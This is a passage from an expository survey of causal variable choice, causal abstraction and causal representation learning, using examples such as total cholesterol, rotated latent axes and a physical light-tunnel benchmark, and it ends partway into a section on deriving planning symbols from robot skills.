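Let the noise terms be independent and normal with mean 0, and let V_Y have variance 10 and V_X variance 0.1. In both models X has variance 1, Y has variance 10 and their covariance is 3. For normal variables with mean 0, those three numbers determine the distribution, so observation alone cannot distinguish the models. But setting X to 1 gives Y a mean of 3 in the first model and 0 in the second. Spirtes and Scheines also point out, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, that if hidden common causes are possible, any observed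 correlation is compatible with an effect of any size, even when we know that the relationship is linear.

Someone therefore has to assume something more, for example that X happens before Y and that nothing else affects both. On his blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, Pearl describes such assumptions as equations among measured variables, each specifying how one variable responds to changes in another.

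Causal reasoning also assumes that X and Y are suitable variables. A person could accept every arrow in a graph and still doubt that its variables are the right ones. Dong notes in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that the standard framework defines effects and interventions relative to variables it assumes are suitable, and has no procedure for checking whether they are.

### The effect of total cholesterol

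Doctors once treated the total amount of cholesterol in the blood as an important cause of heart disease. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, recount that experiments with different diets gave conflicting results, with higher cholesterol apparently raising the risk in some and lowering it in others. The usual explanation is that total cholesterol combines two kinds, LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. (The real biology is less tidy, since drugs that raise HDL have mostly failed to prevent heart disease.)

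Some invented numbers show the problem. Let a person's risk of heart disease, as a percentage, be

$$\text{risk} = 10 + 0.1 \times \text{LDL} - 0.2 \times \text{HDL}$$

and let total cholesterol be LDL + HDL. Someone with an LDL of 130 and an HDL of 50 has a total of 180. There are many ways to raise it to 190:

| What changes (invented numbers) | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 130 | 50 | 180 | 13% |
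| LDL only | 140 | 50 | 190 | 14% |
| HDL only | 130 | 60 | 190 | 11% |
| Two-thirds LDL, one-third HDL | 136.7 | 53.3 | 190 | 13% |

Raising total cholesterol by 10 adds 1 percentage point to the risk if the increase is all LDL and subtracts 2 if it is all HDL, so "Set total cholesterol to 190" has no single effect. Counterfactuals are ambiguous for the same reason. If this person's total had been 170, the risk would have been 12% with less LDL or 15% with less HDL.

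Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation *ambiguous*. In their hypothetical example, each kind of cholesterol is either high or low, and the total is "medium" when exactly one of them is high. The probability of heart disease is 0.8 if the high one is LDL and 0.1 if it is HDL. The rate in the whole population is about 0.48, so setting the total to medium could raise or lower the risk substantially. *Observing* a medium total does have a definite meaning. On their figures, about 61% of people with a medium total have heart disease, because high LDL alone is more common than high HDL alone.

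A randomised trial wouldn't necessarily expose the ambiguity. If every treated patient took the same drug, the trial would produce one clear result, even though a different drug could reach the same total and have the opposite effect. Spirtes and Scheines prefer to report the whole range of possible effects, or "can't tell".

According to Dong, Pearl answers worries about ill-defined interventions by defining an effect in terms of an ideal intervention, which sets the variable and does nothing else. Real treatments do other things too, but that is not a fault in the variable. This answer works if the trouble is a drug's side effects. It does not help with total cholesterol, because total cholesterol is a sum, and even an ideal intervention has to change at least one of its parts.

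Whether a sum such as total cholesterol is a suitable cause depends on the effect in question. In another version of the example, the probability of heart disease depends only on how many of the two kinds of cholesterol are high: 0.1 for neither, 0.3 for one and 0.8 for both. Setting the total to medium then gives a probability of 0.3, whichever kind is high. But HDL also causes an imaginary "Disease 1", with a probability of 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low, so the effect of a medium total on that disease still depends on which kind is high.

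A bad variable can also lead programs to infer the wrong causal graph from data. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, consider a researcher who measures only total cholesterol, Disease 1 and a "Disease 2" that LDL causes. The two diseases are unrelated in the whole population but strongly related among people with a medium total, because those without Disease 1 are less likely to have high HDL and so more likely to have high LDL. On Spirtes and Scheines's figures, 78% of people in this group without Disease 1 have Disease 2, against 49% of those with it. When two variables are independent overall but related once we hold a third fixed, this is the standard sign that both cause the third. A program that relies on this sign will wrongly conclude that the diseases cause the cholesterol level.

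Casini and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. Unlike most variables, a sum has no random variation beyond that of its parts. If the random variation is not normally distributed, statistical methods can separate its independent sources and sometimes show that a variable has none of its own. Data can therefore give some evidence against a variable, though the researcher still has to work out what to use instead.

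### Criteria for choosing variables

In 2016 the philosopher James Woodward, whose account of causation in terms of interventions Dong builds on, proposed several criteria for choosing variables. They include the following:

- There should be a clear way to intervene on each variable by itself.
- Intervening on a variable should have a definite effect on the other variables of interest. LDL and HDL meet this criterion in the example and their total does not.
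- It should be possible to combine any value of one variable with any value of the others.
- The relationships between the variables should be stable, so that they continue to hold when background conditions change.
- The resulting graph should be sparse, with relatively few arrows.

An example from Beckers and Halpern shows how variables can fail the third criterion. In a grid of 100 × 100 pixels, each black or white, one variable counts the black pixels in the upper half and another counts those in the left half. If all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, at least 2,500 in the left half are too, because the halves overlap. We therefore can't set the first count to 5,000 and the second to 0. A graph that treated the two counts as separately adjustable would allow impossible interventions.

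Most of these criteria concern how variables relate to one another, so they apply to sets of variables rather than to individual variables. They also depend on the researcher's goal. Woodward denies that this makes causation subjective, because once the goal is causal explanation, the system being studied determines which variables serve that goal well.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, is less confident that an interventionist can rule out bad variables. She argues that Woodward's original 2003 account did not effectively constrain the choice of variables, so it either gave no reason to prefer high-level explanations or led to ones that are far too abstract. For example, a variable could have two values, "in a state that leads to heart disease" and "not in such a state". It would predict heart disease perfectly but explain almost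 nothing. The requirement for a clear way to intervene counts against this variable, because a doctor couldn't tell from it what to change, but that requirement is also the hardest to make precise.

Greene (2020), in *Nomadic concepts, variable choice, and the social sciences*, argues that the criteria are even harder to apply in the social sciences. Dong's example is race. People disagree about whether race is biological, social or a mixture, so they also disagree about what changing a person's race would involve, and more data alone won't settle that. Dong thinks Pearl is too relaxed in treating race like obesity or any other biological attribute. In such cases it may be better to replace the variable with more specific ones.

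Coarse variables are often easier to measure and cover more cases than fine ones, so Dong does not recommend always choosing the finest available. Biodiversity, for instance, has no fixed effect on how stable an ecosystem is, because two habitats can have equal biodiversity but very different interactions between species. It may still be a useful causal variable if we compare only ecosystems whose species interact in similar ways.

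### Grue variables

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the colour word "grue". A thing is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. "Bleen" is the same with the colours reversed. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green", so the date in our definition of "grue" is not a reason to dismiss it as the more complicated word.

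Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, applies this idea to causal models. Spirtes's *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* shows that two different sets of variables can describe one causal system equally well, and Eberhardt extends this result to linear structural equation models in general. The result suggests that there may be no uniquely correct set of variables.

Spirtes's example begins with two particles on a line. Each stays where it is until something moves it, and their starting positions are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. We can also describe the pair by its midpoint and the gap between the particles. These too stay the same until something changes them, and they are also independent and normally distributed. Suppose one particle is at 0 and the other at 4, and we move the first to 2. We have intervened on one variable if we describe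 the particles by their positions, but on two if we use the midpoint, which changes from 2 to 3, and the gap, which changes from 4 to 2. Spirtes's general point is that whether an action manipulates a given variable depends on which other variables are in the set.

A translation can even remove an arrow. Let X be the amount of fertiliser a plant receives and Y its growth, with Y := 3X + U_Y as before. Define the plant's "surplus" as D = Y − 3X. In this model D equals U_Y, which is independent of X, so a graph of X and D has no arrow at all. We can still recover growth, because Y = D + 3X, and the two descriptions agree about every action:

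| Action | In terms of X and Y | In terms of X and D |
|---|---|---|
| Give 1 unit of fertiliser | Set X to 1 | Set X to 1 |
| Trim or stretch every plant's growth to 5 | Set Y to 5 | Set D to 5 − 3X, which depends on X |
| Adjust growth to 2 more than three times the fertiliser | Set Y to 3X + 2, which depends on X | Set D to 2 |

The influence of fertiliser on growth is now part of a variable's definition rather than an equation. An intervention that is ordinary in one set of variables looks contrived in the other.

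Eberhardt considers whether we could use interventions or a preference for simpler systems to choose between such sets. Simplicity does not reliably favour the familiar set, since the graph of X and D has fewer arrows. Interventions help only if we can identify them without first choosing the variables. We might do this by starting with physical actions, such as opening a bag of fertiliser or picking up the shears. A gardener can measure growth with a ruler, but has to know both growth and fertiliser to calculate the surplus.

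Woodward's stability criterion gives another reason to prefer growth to the surplus as a variable. Suppose that in a different soil each unit of fertiliser adds 4 to growth. The arrow from X to Y remains, and only its coefficient changes. But D is now X + U_Y, so fertiliser affects the surplus. The graph with no arrow from X to D was correct only where the effect on growth was exactly 3. This reason rests on evidence and not just a preference for familiar words, but it requires observations in more than one soil and would not rule out every possible translation.

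Philosophers disagree about whether causation itself is relative to a set of variables. Woodward first defined causes relative to such a set, but later changed his most general definition so that one thing causes another if there is *some* set in which the relation holds. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends the relative view. In the fertiliser example, the dispute makes no practical difference, because anyone who knows the definition of D can predict the effect of every action in either vocabulary.

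### When a coarse model is faithful to a detailed one

Both descriptions in the fertiliser example carry the same information, but most useful variables discard some. A litre of gas contains around 10²² molecules, but engineers describe it by its temperature and pressure. This works because, for practical purposes, heating the gas has the same effect on its pressure whatever the individual molecules are doing.

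Rubenstein and colleagues made the idea exact. Suppose we have a detailed model L and a coarse model H. A function τ summarises each detailed state as a coarse one, for example by adding LDL and HDL. A second function, ω, matches each allowed intervention i on the detailed model with one on the coarse model. The coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if, for every allowed i,

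$$\tau\!\left(P_L^{\,do(i)}\right) = P_H^{\,do(\omega(i))}$$

Here P is the probability distribution each model gives after the intervention. On the left, we intervene in the detailed model and then summarise the result. On the right, we summarise the intervention first and then carry it out in the coarse model. The two results must be the same distribution. Every coarse intervention must also correspond to at least one detailed one. If one detailed intervention adds to another without undoing it, the coarse version of the first must also add to the coarse version of the second without undoing it. This agreement between models is the core of *causal abstraction*.

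Total cholesterol fails the test. Start with the same person and compare two interventions on the detailed model:

1. Set LDL to 140 and HDL to 50. The risk becomes 14%, and the summary is "total 190, risk 14%".
2. Set LDL to 130 and HDL to 60. The risk becomes 11%, and the summary is "total 190, risk 11%".

The other route turns both interventions into "set the total to 190". The coarse model can make only one prediction for that intervention, so it must be wrong about at least one of the original two, whatever equation it uses.

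A model that uses only total cholesterol can be faithful if we allow fewer interventions. For people whose HDL is 50, and treatments that change only LDL, the equation risk = 0.1 × total − 5 is exactly right. At totals of 180 and 190 it gives 13% and 14%. A model's faithfulness therefore depends on which interventions we intend to use it for. Beckers and Halpern give the example of 99 voters in three groups of 33, where everyone in a group responds to advertisements in the same way. A coarse model with only each group's total vote can represent the effects of the advertisements. It cannot represent changing one particular person's vote, because the group's total would still depend on the other 32.

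For linear models in which one group of variables affects another, Rubenstein and colleagues prove that each group can be replaced by its average if every cause has the same total effect on the outcomes. Suppose a company advertises on radio and on posters in two towns. An extra 10 spent on radio adds 3 to sales in the first town and 1 in the second, and an extra 10 spent on posters adds 2 in each. Total sales rise by 4 either way, so total spending is a suitable cause of total sales. It is not a suitable cause of sales in the first town, which rise by 3 if the extra 10 goes to radio and by 2 if it goes to posters. For cholesterol, the corresponding effects are unequal, at 0.1 and −0.2.

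Beckers and Halpern showed that the definition of an exact transformation is too permissive, partly because the modeller can freely choose ω, the map from one model's interventions to the other's. In one of their examples, X₁ causes X₂ in one model but not in another. If the second model allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value, we can match each of these with setting X₁ alone in the first model. Each model then counts as an exact transformation of the other, though they disagree about what causes what. A convenient choice of probabilities can similarly hide differences between models.

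Their stricter definition removes these freedoms. The two routes must agree for every setting of the background conditions, every coarse state must summarise some detailed state, and τ itself determines how interventions match. For example, setting LDL to 140 and HDL to 50 fixes the total at 190 and lets the model determine the risk, so it counts only as setting the total to 190. Beckers and Halpern expect the most useful kind to be *constructive abstraction*, in which each coarse variable also summarises its own separate group of detailed variables. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls this perhaps the paradigm case and notes its use for AI models, where researchers compare a trained network with a simpler causal model of what it computes.

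The same test applies when medical researchers treat several versions of a treatment as one. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) shows that merging the versions gives a valid abstraction if, for each person, every version leads to the same outcome. Researchers can therefore use one variable for two brands of a pill with identical effects, but not for two diets that change different kinds of cholesterol.

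The test requires a detailed model to compare with the coarse one. A doctor in the 1950s who had never heard of LDL and HDL could have noticed that trials disagreed, but could not have checked total cholesterol against its parts. The detailed variables may themselves summarize something finer, and Rubenstein and colleagues say there is no such thing as a "correct" model.

A model that passes the test also isn't necessarily useful. Deleting heart disease from the detailed model while keeping LDL and HDL is an exact transformation, because no other variable in the model depends on heart disease, but a cardiologist would have no use for the resulting model. Rubenstein and colleagues offer no rule for choosing among the transformations that pass, so a person, or a method that learns variables from data, still has to propose which ones to try.

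## Learning causal variables from raw data

A doctor can measure LDL and HDL separately, but a camera records only the brightness of its pixels. Causal representation learning assumes that a few hidden causal variables produced such data. Call them S = (S₁, …, S_d). They follow a structural causal model, and a *mixing function* g turns them into what the instruments record:

$$X = g(S)$$

In a photograph of balls on a table, S could be the balls' coordinates, X the pixels, and g the process by which the light and the camera turn those coordinates into pixels. The learner receives many samples of X and has to work out S, g, and the causal graph that connects the parts of S.

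### When data can settle the answer

For some problems of this kind, no amount of data is enough. A model is *identifiable* if different settings of its unknown parts always produce different distributions of data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain this with coins. If we flip a real coin often enough, we learn its probability of heads. Now suppose a computer simulates the coin by drawing a number from a normal distribution and reporting heads whenever the number is at least 0. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation, so we can't learn the mean from any number of flips. For example, a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4.

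Hidden variables have no labels or units that a learner could read off the data, so nobody expects to recover them exactly. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) states the usual goal, which is that each learned variable Zⱼ should correspond to exactly one true variable:

$$Z_j = \psi_j\big(S_{\pi(j)}\big)$$

Here π reorders the variables and ψⱼ is an invertible function, such as the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. These changes are harmless because setting one learned variable still sets one true variable. A weaker goal is to recover variables in blocks. For example, two learned numbers might together give a ball's position, although neither is a coordinate by itself.

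### Turning the axes by 45 degrees

Suppose that two motors move a ball over a board, each along its own rail, while a camera takes photographs at random moments. The ball's positions along the two rails, S₁ and S₂, are independent and have normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. We can describe the same positions with axes turned by 45 degrees:

$$R_1 = \frac{S_1 + S_2}{\sqrt 2} \qquad\qquad R_2 = \frac{S_2 - S_1}{\sqrt 2}$$

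R₁ and R₂ are also independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability of finding the ball at a given point depends only on its squared distance from the centre, S₁² + S₂², which rotating the axes does not change. The positions in the photographs therefore form the same round cloud whichever way the rails run. A learner can explain the photographs equally well with S₁ and S₂ or with R₁ and R₂, because it can include the rotation in its estimate of g.

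However, the two models predict different results for interventions. If we set S₁ to 2, the ball's average position is S₁ = 2, S₂ = 0, whereas if we set R₁ to 2, it is S₁ = 1.41, S₂ = 1.41. Someone who wants to control the ball needs to know which model is right, but can't learn this from the photographs.

The problem gets worse if the hidden variables can affect one another. If S₂ equals S₁ plus some independent normal noise, the cloud is a stretched version of the round one, and the learner can include the stretching in g too. So the photographs do not even show whether one variable affects the other.

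Other distributions are easier, as long as g is linear. If S₁ and S₂ are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the positions fill a square. Relative to the turned axes, this square is a diamond, so R₂ must be 0 whenever R₁ is at its maximum. R₁ and R₂ are no longer independent, so a learner that looks for independent variables can reject them. *Independent component analysis*, a standard method for separating mixed signals such as overlapping voices, uses this principle. It recovers the original signals, up to their order, sign and scale, if they are independent and at most one is normal.

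### Nonlinear mixing

Most real-world mixing functions are nonlinear, which makes independence much less informative. In 1999 Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved that independent variables can be constructed from any data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023), in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning*, trace the construction back to work by Georges Darmois in the 1950s.

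People's heights and weights provide an example. Let Z₁ be a person's percentile for height, and let Z₂ be their percentile for weight among people of exactly the same height. At every height, Z₂ is spread evenly from 0 to 100, so it is independent of Z₁. A learner that looks only for independence could therefore conclude that height is one of the hidden variables behind the data. Had it started with weight, it could have concluded the same about weight. Hyvärinen and colleagues call such a conclusion absurd, since it would make the first thing we happen to measure a hidden cause. The 1999 paper also proposed a way to avoid this by strongly restricting the nonlinearity, as Hyvärinen notes in *Publications*, the annotated list of papers on his website.

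Many researchers still hoped that neural networks would find the right variables in practice. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues tested this hope in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). They first proved a similar theorem, that for any set of two or more independent hidden variables, there are infinitely many other sets with the same distribution in which every variable depends on all the original ones.

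Locatello and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, networks that compress each image into a few numbers and then reconstruct the image from them. They tested six methods of encouraging these numbers to be independent of one another, running each method at six strengths, from 50 random starts, on seven sets of simple images, for a total of 12,600 networks. They knew the true factors behind each image, such as an object's shape and position, so they could check whether each number responded to only one factor.

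The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random start. A run with a poor setting could therefore beat one with a good setting by luck, and the researchers found no reliable way to recognise the lucky runs without knowing the true factors. The best settings for one set of images matched or beat randomly chosen settings on another set only 59% of the time, even by the same measure. Higher scores also did not reliably reduce the number of examples needed for a later learning task.

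The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data may have structure that a suitable inductive bias could exploit. Somebody still has to choose that bias, and these experiments suggest that the usual ones were not enough.

### Extra information that removes the ambiguity

Observing the ball under changing conditions can reveal the direction of the rails. Suppose that in the second hour the first motor becomes more erratic and the variance of S₁ rises from 1 to 4, while S₂ stays the same. The round cloud stretches along the first rail. R₁ and R₂ were independent in the first hour, but now they have a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so a learner that requires independence in both hours can rule them out. (If both variances had risen to 4, the cloud would have stayed round and the learner would have gained nothing.)

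*Time-contrastive learning*, which Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka introduced in 2016, applies this idea to nonlinear mixing. It divides a recording into segments and trains a network to predict which segment each observation came from. To predict this well, the network has to detect how the hidden variables' distributions change between segments. The segments can also be different hospitals or laboratories instead of periods of time, provided that the mixing stays the same and the distributions of the hidden variables differ enough.

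Paired observations also help. If we photograph the ball before and after moving one motor, and nothing else changes, the ball's displacement points along that motor's rail. The survey of the field in *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) includes a result of this kind where the learner does not know which variable changed in each pair. Such pairs are hard to get outside a simulation. For example, we cannot observe the same cell at the same moment both with and without a drug. Recording one event with two instruments, such as a camera and a microphone, is often easier. Variables that affect both recordings can then be separated, as a block, from those that affect only one.

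Interventions don't have to come in matched pairs either. If we hold the first motor still and photograph the ball many times, the positions form a line along the second rail. Robots are a convenient source of such data because their motors can carry out the interventions. *ROPES* (2025), for example, treats a robot arm's joint angles as hidden variables behind camera images of the arm.

### A theorem about fixing one variable

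Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, proved that holding a variable still is enough to identify it for a wide class of mixing functions. They make three assumptions:

1. The mixing function g is a polynomial of known degree, with coefficients that guarantee that different hidden states produce different observations.
2. The possible values of the hidden variables include some solid region, however small.
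3. In a second set of data, someone has fixed one hidden variable, Sᵢ, at a constant value. The remaining variables still fill some solid region of their own.

The learner trains an encoder, which turns each observation into d numbers, and a decoder, which turns the numbers back into the observation. The decoder must be a polynomial of the same degree as g, and the reconstruction must be perfect. One of the encoder's numbers, Z_k, must also stay constant throughout the second set of data. Under these conditions

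$$Z_k = e\,S_i + b$$

where e and b are constants and e is not 0. The learner has found the variable that someone fixed, apart from its scale and starting point.

The first of the proof's two steps shows that, if reconstruction is perfect, the learned variables must be linear functions of the hidden ones, plus constants. With a single hidden variable S and polynomials of degree 2, the decoder builds the observation from Z and Z², and g builds the same observation from S and S². The two match only if Z and Z² are both polynomials in S of degree 2 or less. If Z contained S², then Z² would contain S⁴, so Z must have the form aS + c.

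With two hidden variables, the same reasoning gives Z₁ = aS₁ + bS₂ + c. The second step uses the intervention, which holds S₁ constant while S₂ still varies, so Z₁ can stay constant only if b = 0. The turned axes fail this test because, with S₁ fixed at 2, R₁ rises from 1.41 to 2.12 as S₂ goes from 0 to 1.

The learner doesn't need to know which variable someone fixed or at what value, and the theorem assumes nothing about the causal graph. With a separate dataset for each fixed variable, the learner can identify them all. If g is not a polynomial, the learner can still recover a variable approximately, but it needs data with that variable fixed at many values.

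### Interventions that leave a variable random

Most experiments can't hold a variable exactly constant. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, studied interventions that cut a variable off from its causes but leave it random, with a new mean or variance. They allow any smooth mixing function that gives different observations for different hidden states, but they require the hidden variables to be normally distributed and to affect one another linearly.

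They train a network to distinguish ordinary observations from those made under each intervention. This works because g is the same in both cases. However much g stretches or squeezes the data near a particular image, it changes both probabilities by the same factor, which cancels when we divide one by the other. Suppose that S₁ has no causes, and that an intervention raises its mean from 0 to 1 while its variance stays at 1. The logarithm of the odds that an image x came from the intervened data is then

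$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{intervened}}(x)}{p_{\text{ordinary}}(x)} = -\frac{(s_1-1)^2}{2} + \frac{s_1^2}{2} = s_1 - \frac12$$

where s₁ is the value of S₁ behind that image. A network that estimates these odds perfectly has therefore found S₁, no matter how complicated g is. For a variable with causes, the formula has a further term that shows how the variable normally depends on them, so the learner can recover the graph as well.

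Buchholz and colleagues show that every hidden variable needs at least one intervention. The type of intervention also matters. If the interventions change a variable's dependence on its causes without removing it, one can learn only which variables are upstream of which. If they change only the noise of variables that have causes, the data may be compatible with any causal graph. Fixing a variable at a constant value, which Ahuja and colleagues rely on, does not give the same guarantee when the mixing is this general.

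The method did well on computer-drawn pictures of balls, where the hidden variables were the balls' coordinates. Buchholz and colleagues matched each learned variable with a true one and averaged the correlations, so a perfect score is 1. The method scored 0.87 with two balls, 0.94 with five and 0.89 with ten. An ordinary variational autoencoder scored between 0.19 and 0.31.

### Grouping images by their effects

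Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) proposed a different approach, *causal feature learning*, in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*. It starts with an effect that somebody wants to explain and groups together all the images that produce it equally often, without assuming that there is one true set of hidden variables to recover.

In their main example, an image can contain a vertical bar, a horizontal bar, both or neither. Some behaviour T, such as an animal's response, is more likely if the image contains a horizontal bar. A hidden condition also makes T more likely, and it happens to put a vertical bar in the image. The vertical bar is a good predictor of T but does not cause it. With invented numbers, the probabilities might be as follows:

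| The image contains | Chance of T when we observe the image | Chance of T when an experimenter inserts the image |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bar | 10% | 25% |
| Vertical only | 40% | 25% |
| Horizontal only | 50% | 65% |
| Both bars | 80% | 65% |

When the experimenter chooses the image, a vertical bar is no longer evidence of the hidden condition, which holds half the time with or without the bar. The four groups in the observed data therefore merge into two, images with a horizontal bar and images without one, and these are the two values of the causal variable.

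Chalupka and colleagues prove that this pattern is typical. Images with the same chance of T in ordinary data almost always have the same effect on T. An experimenter can therefore test one image from each observed group, four in this example, instead of every image. Exceptions require exact coincidences, which have probability zero if the numbers vary freely. For example, if each bar added exactly 40 percentage points to the observed chance of T, images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar would both have a chance of 50%. They would then be in the same group, and testing one image would give the wrong answer for half of the group.

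In a simulation of the bars, a neural network learned to alter images to switch the behaviour on or off. At first, about 40% of its alterations failed. After twenty rounds of testing, only about 6% failed, and the network had learned not to change the vertical bars. In a second experiment, people judged whether altered pictures of handwritten digits showed a particular number. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) extends the approach so that the program groups the possible effects as well as the causes.

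A variable built this way has a definite effect by construction. The method would never group together two cholesterol levels that carry different risks, as total cholesterol does. However, its variable is close to the one Franklin-Hall complained about, "in a state that leads to heart disease", because its values are just the different probabilities of the effect. A person has to look at the images in a group and notice that they all contain a horizontal bar. The network that alters images helps by showing what has to change.

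### A test with coloured light

Researchers have tested most methods for causal representation learning on artificial data that satisfied the methods' own assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, built a physical test instead. Their apparatus is a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarising filters in between. The five true causes are the brightness of the light's red, green and blue components and the angles of the two filters. The researchers set all five, so they know what a method should find.

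The optics of the system are simple. Each colour's brightness in the image is roughly proportional to the setting of its light, until the camera overexposes. The filters dim the light according to the difference between their angles, and reflections around the edge of the image show where each filter is. The images contain enough information to recover all five causes, since a network trained with the correct answers can do so.

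Gamella and colleagues chose three methods, each representing a family that uses a different kind of extra information. The first, by Buchholz and colleagues, received 60,000 images, made up of 10,000 with no intervention and, for each cause, 10,000 with an intervention on that cause. On images from a simulator of the tunnel, its learned variables had an average correlation of 0.89 with the true ones. On the real images, the correlation fell to 0.29, and five random starts produced very different causal graphs. The real images differ from the simulated ones mainly because the real light flickers and the real sensors are noisy, whereas the simulator always produces the same image from the same settings.

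The second method compared the camera images with readings from other sensors in the tunnel. It recovered the three colours by finding what the images had in common with the light sensor readings. It failed to recover the filter angles, even though the sensors it used for the angles measure them almost directly. The researchers think the angles may be hard to find in the images without labelled examples.

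CITRIS, the third method, uses sequences of images and requires the researchers to specify which cause they changed at each step. A method scores 1 if each cause can be predicted perfectly from the part of the representation assigned to it. CITRIS averaged 0.09 on the real data and 0.12 on the simulated data, so noise in the real data cannot be the main reason for its low score. Its developers had used the true causes to select the best of their trained networks. Gamella and colleagues left out this step because a user who knew the true causes would not need the method.

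These are serious failures on such a simple system, but they do not show that the theorems are wrong. The theorems assume unlimited data and perfect training, and Gamella and colleagues could not rule out that a different network design would have done better. Their test was also easier than a real application in one respect, because they chose the causal relations among the five settings to suit each method. The physical system determined only the mixing.

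Programs that are given the variables have also had mixed results on data from the light tunnel. *CDFM* (2026) reports strong results for a network trained entirely on artificial examples to infer causal graphs. In *CausalArena* (2026), an established program, GIES, found 72% of the true arrows, but only 42% of the arrows it drew were correct. Supplying the variables evidently helps, but finding the causal links between them is still not easy.

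It is difficult even to measure whether a method has recovered the true variables. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) found that every standard measure fails in at least one common situation. For example, if two true variables have a correlation of 0.9 and a method learns the first one twice, its average correlation with the true variables is high, (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95, even though it missed the second variable entirely. *CausalVerse* (2025) provides realistic simulated scenes whose causal variables the researchers know, as a compromise between artificial data and real systems.

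### What someone still has to supply

None of these methods starts from raw data alone.

| Method | Supplied | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and colleagues | Number of variables, degree of the polynomial, which data follow an intervention | The variables that someone fixed |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Which data are ordinary, a separate set of data for each intervention | The variables, the graph, which variable each intervention changed |
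| Comparison of sensors, as tested in the tunnel | Which measurements belong together, which learned numbers they share | The shared variables, as a block |
| CITRIS | Order in time, which variable changed at each step | The variables |
| Chalupka and colleagues | The effect of interest, a way to test altered images | The groups of images |

In principle, the theorem of Buchholz and colleagues also determines the number of hidden variables. But in their experiments they intervened on each variable exactly once, so they knew the number from the start. Without that knowledge, a researcher cannot easily tell whether the interventions have covered every variable, and in biology they usually have not. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) notes that experiments on cells typically alter only a small subset of genes, because altering all of them would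 be too expensive or technically impossible. It argues for methods designed to work with this partial coverage.

Most of the methods also need someone to record when an intervention happened. A learner that acts for itself can meet this need more easily, because it can keep track of its own actions. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (Torresan and Baltieri, 2024) describes an experiment in which rats learned that a light came before both a noise and food. The rats searched for food when the noise occurred by itself, but searched less when they had caused it by pressing a lever, as if they understood that their own noise was no evidence of the light. The experiment shows how a learner could use its own actions to distinguish causes from mere signs, though it does not prove that rats reason about interventions.

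By choosing what to hold fixed, an experimenter also partly chooses which variables a method finds. Suppose a gardener trims plants so that their growth is always 2 more than three times the fertiliser they received. This holds the plants' "surplus" constant while their growth varies, so the method of Ahuja and colleagues would identify the surplus as the causal variable. If an experiment held total cholesterol at 190 and let LDL and HDL vary, the method would likewise recover total cholesterol, even though setting it has no single effect on heart disease. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that identifiability concerns what the evidence allows us to recover, not which entities exist.

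## Deriving symbols from the actions an agent can take

Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2018) argue in *From Skills to Symbols* that an agent's skills determine the symbols it needs for planning. A *skill* here is a control program that runs until it finishes, such as one that drives a robot to a table. They start with a list of the agent's skills and use it to work out which symbols the agent needs.

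Their first example is a robot that must fetch a key and open a lock in a small grid, a much larger grid, or a real room, where it uses cameras and motors. If the robot has skills for approaching the key, approaching the lock, picking up the key and using it, it can plan in all three settings with four yes-or-no facts: whether it is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key, and whether the lock is open. The skills are harder to build in a more complicated world, but planning still requires only these four facts.

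### Symbols as sets of states

A *state* is the full list of numbers that describes the robot and its surroundings. A skill's *precondition set* contains every state from which the robot can run the skill. Its *effect set* contains every state the robot might be in afterwards. A symbol is a name for a set of states and a test the robot can run to check whether its current state is in that set. The symbol is therefore grounded from the start, whereas the author of a hand-written planning operator has to add the grounding later.

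To see why these sets are enough, take a plan that consists of skills o₁, …, oₙ. Let Z₀ be the set of possible starting states, and let Zⱼ be the set of states the robot might be in after j skills. The robot is certain to be able to carry out the plan exactly when

$$Z_{j-1} \subseteq \text{Pre}(o_j) \quad \text{for every } j \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n$$

where Pre(oⱼ) is the precondition set of skill oⱼ, and ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. If even one possible state lies outside the precondition set, the robot could get stuck there. A goal fits the same scheme if we treat it as a final skill that the robot can run only in the goal states.

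The robot also has to calculate each Zⱼ. If a skill always ends in the same small region, Zⱼ is its effect set. Most skills change only part of the state. Opening a door, for example, doesn't move the table. For these skills, the robot takes the previous set, drops any restriction on the quantities that the skill changes, and adds the restrictions from the effect set.

### Walking to a door and opening it

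Suppose the state consists of two numbers, a robot's position x along a corridor in metres and the angle θ of a door in degrees. The door is at 8 metres, and the robot has two skills.

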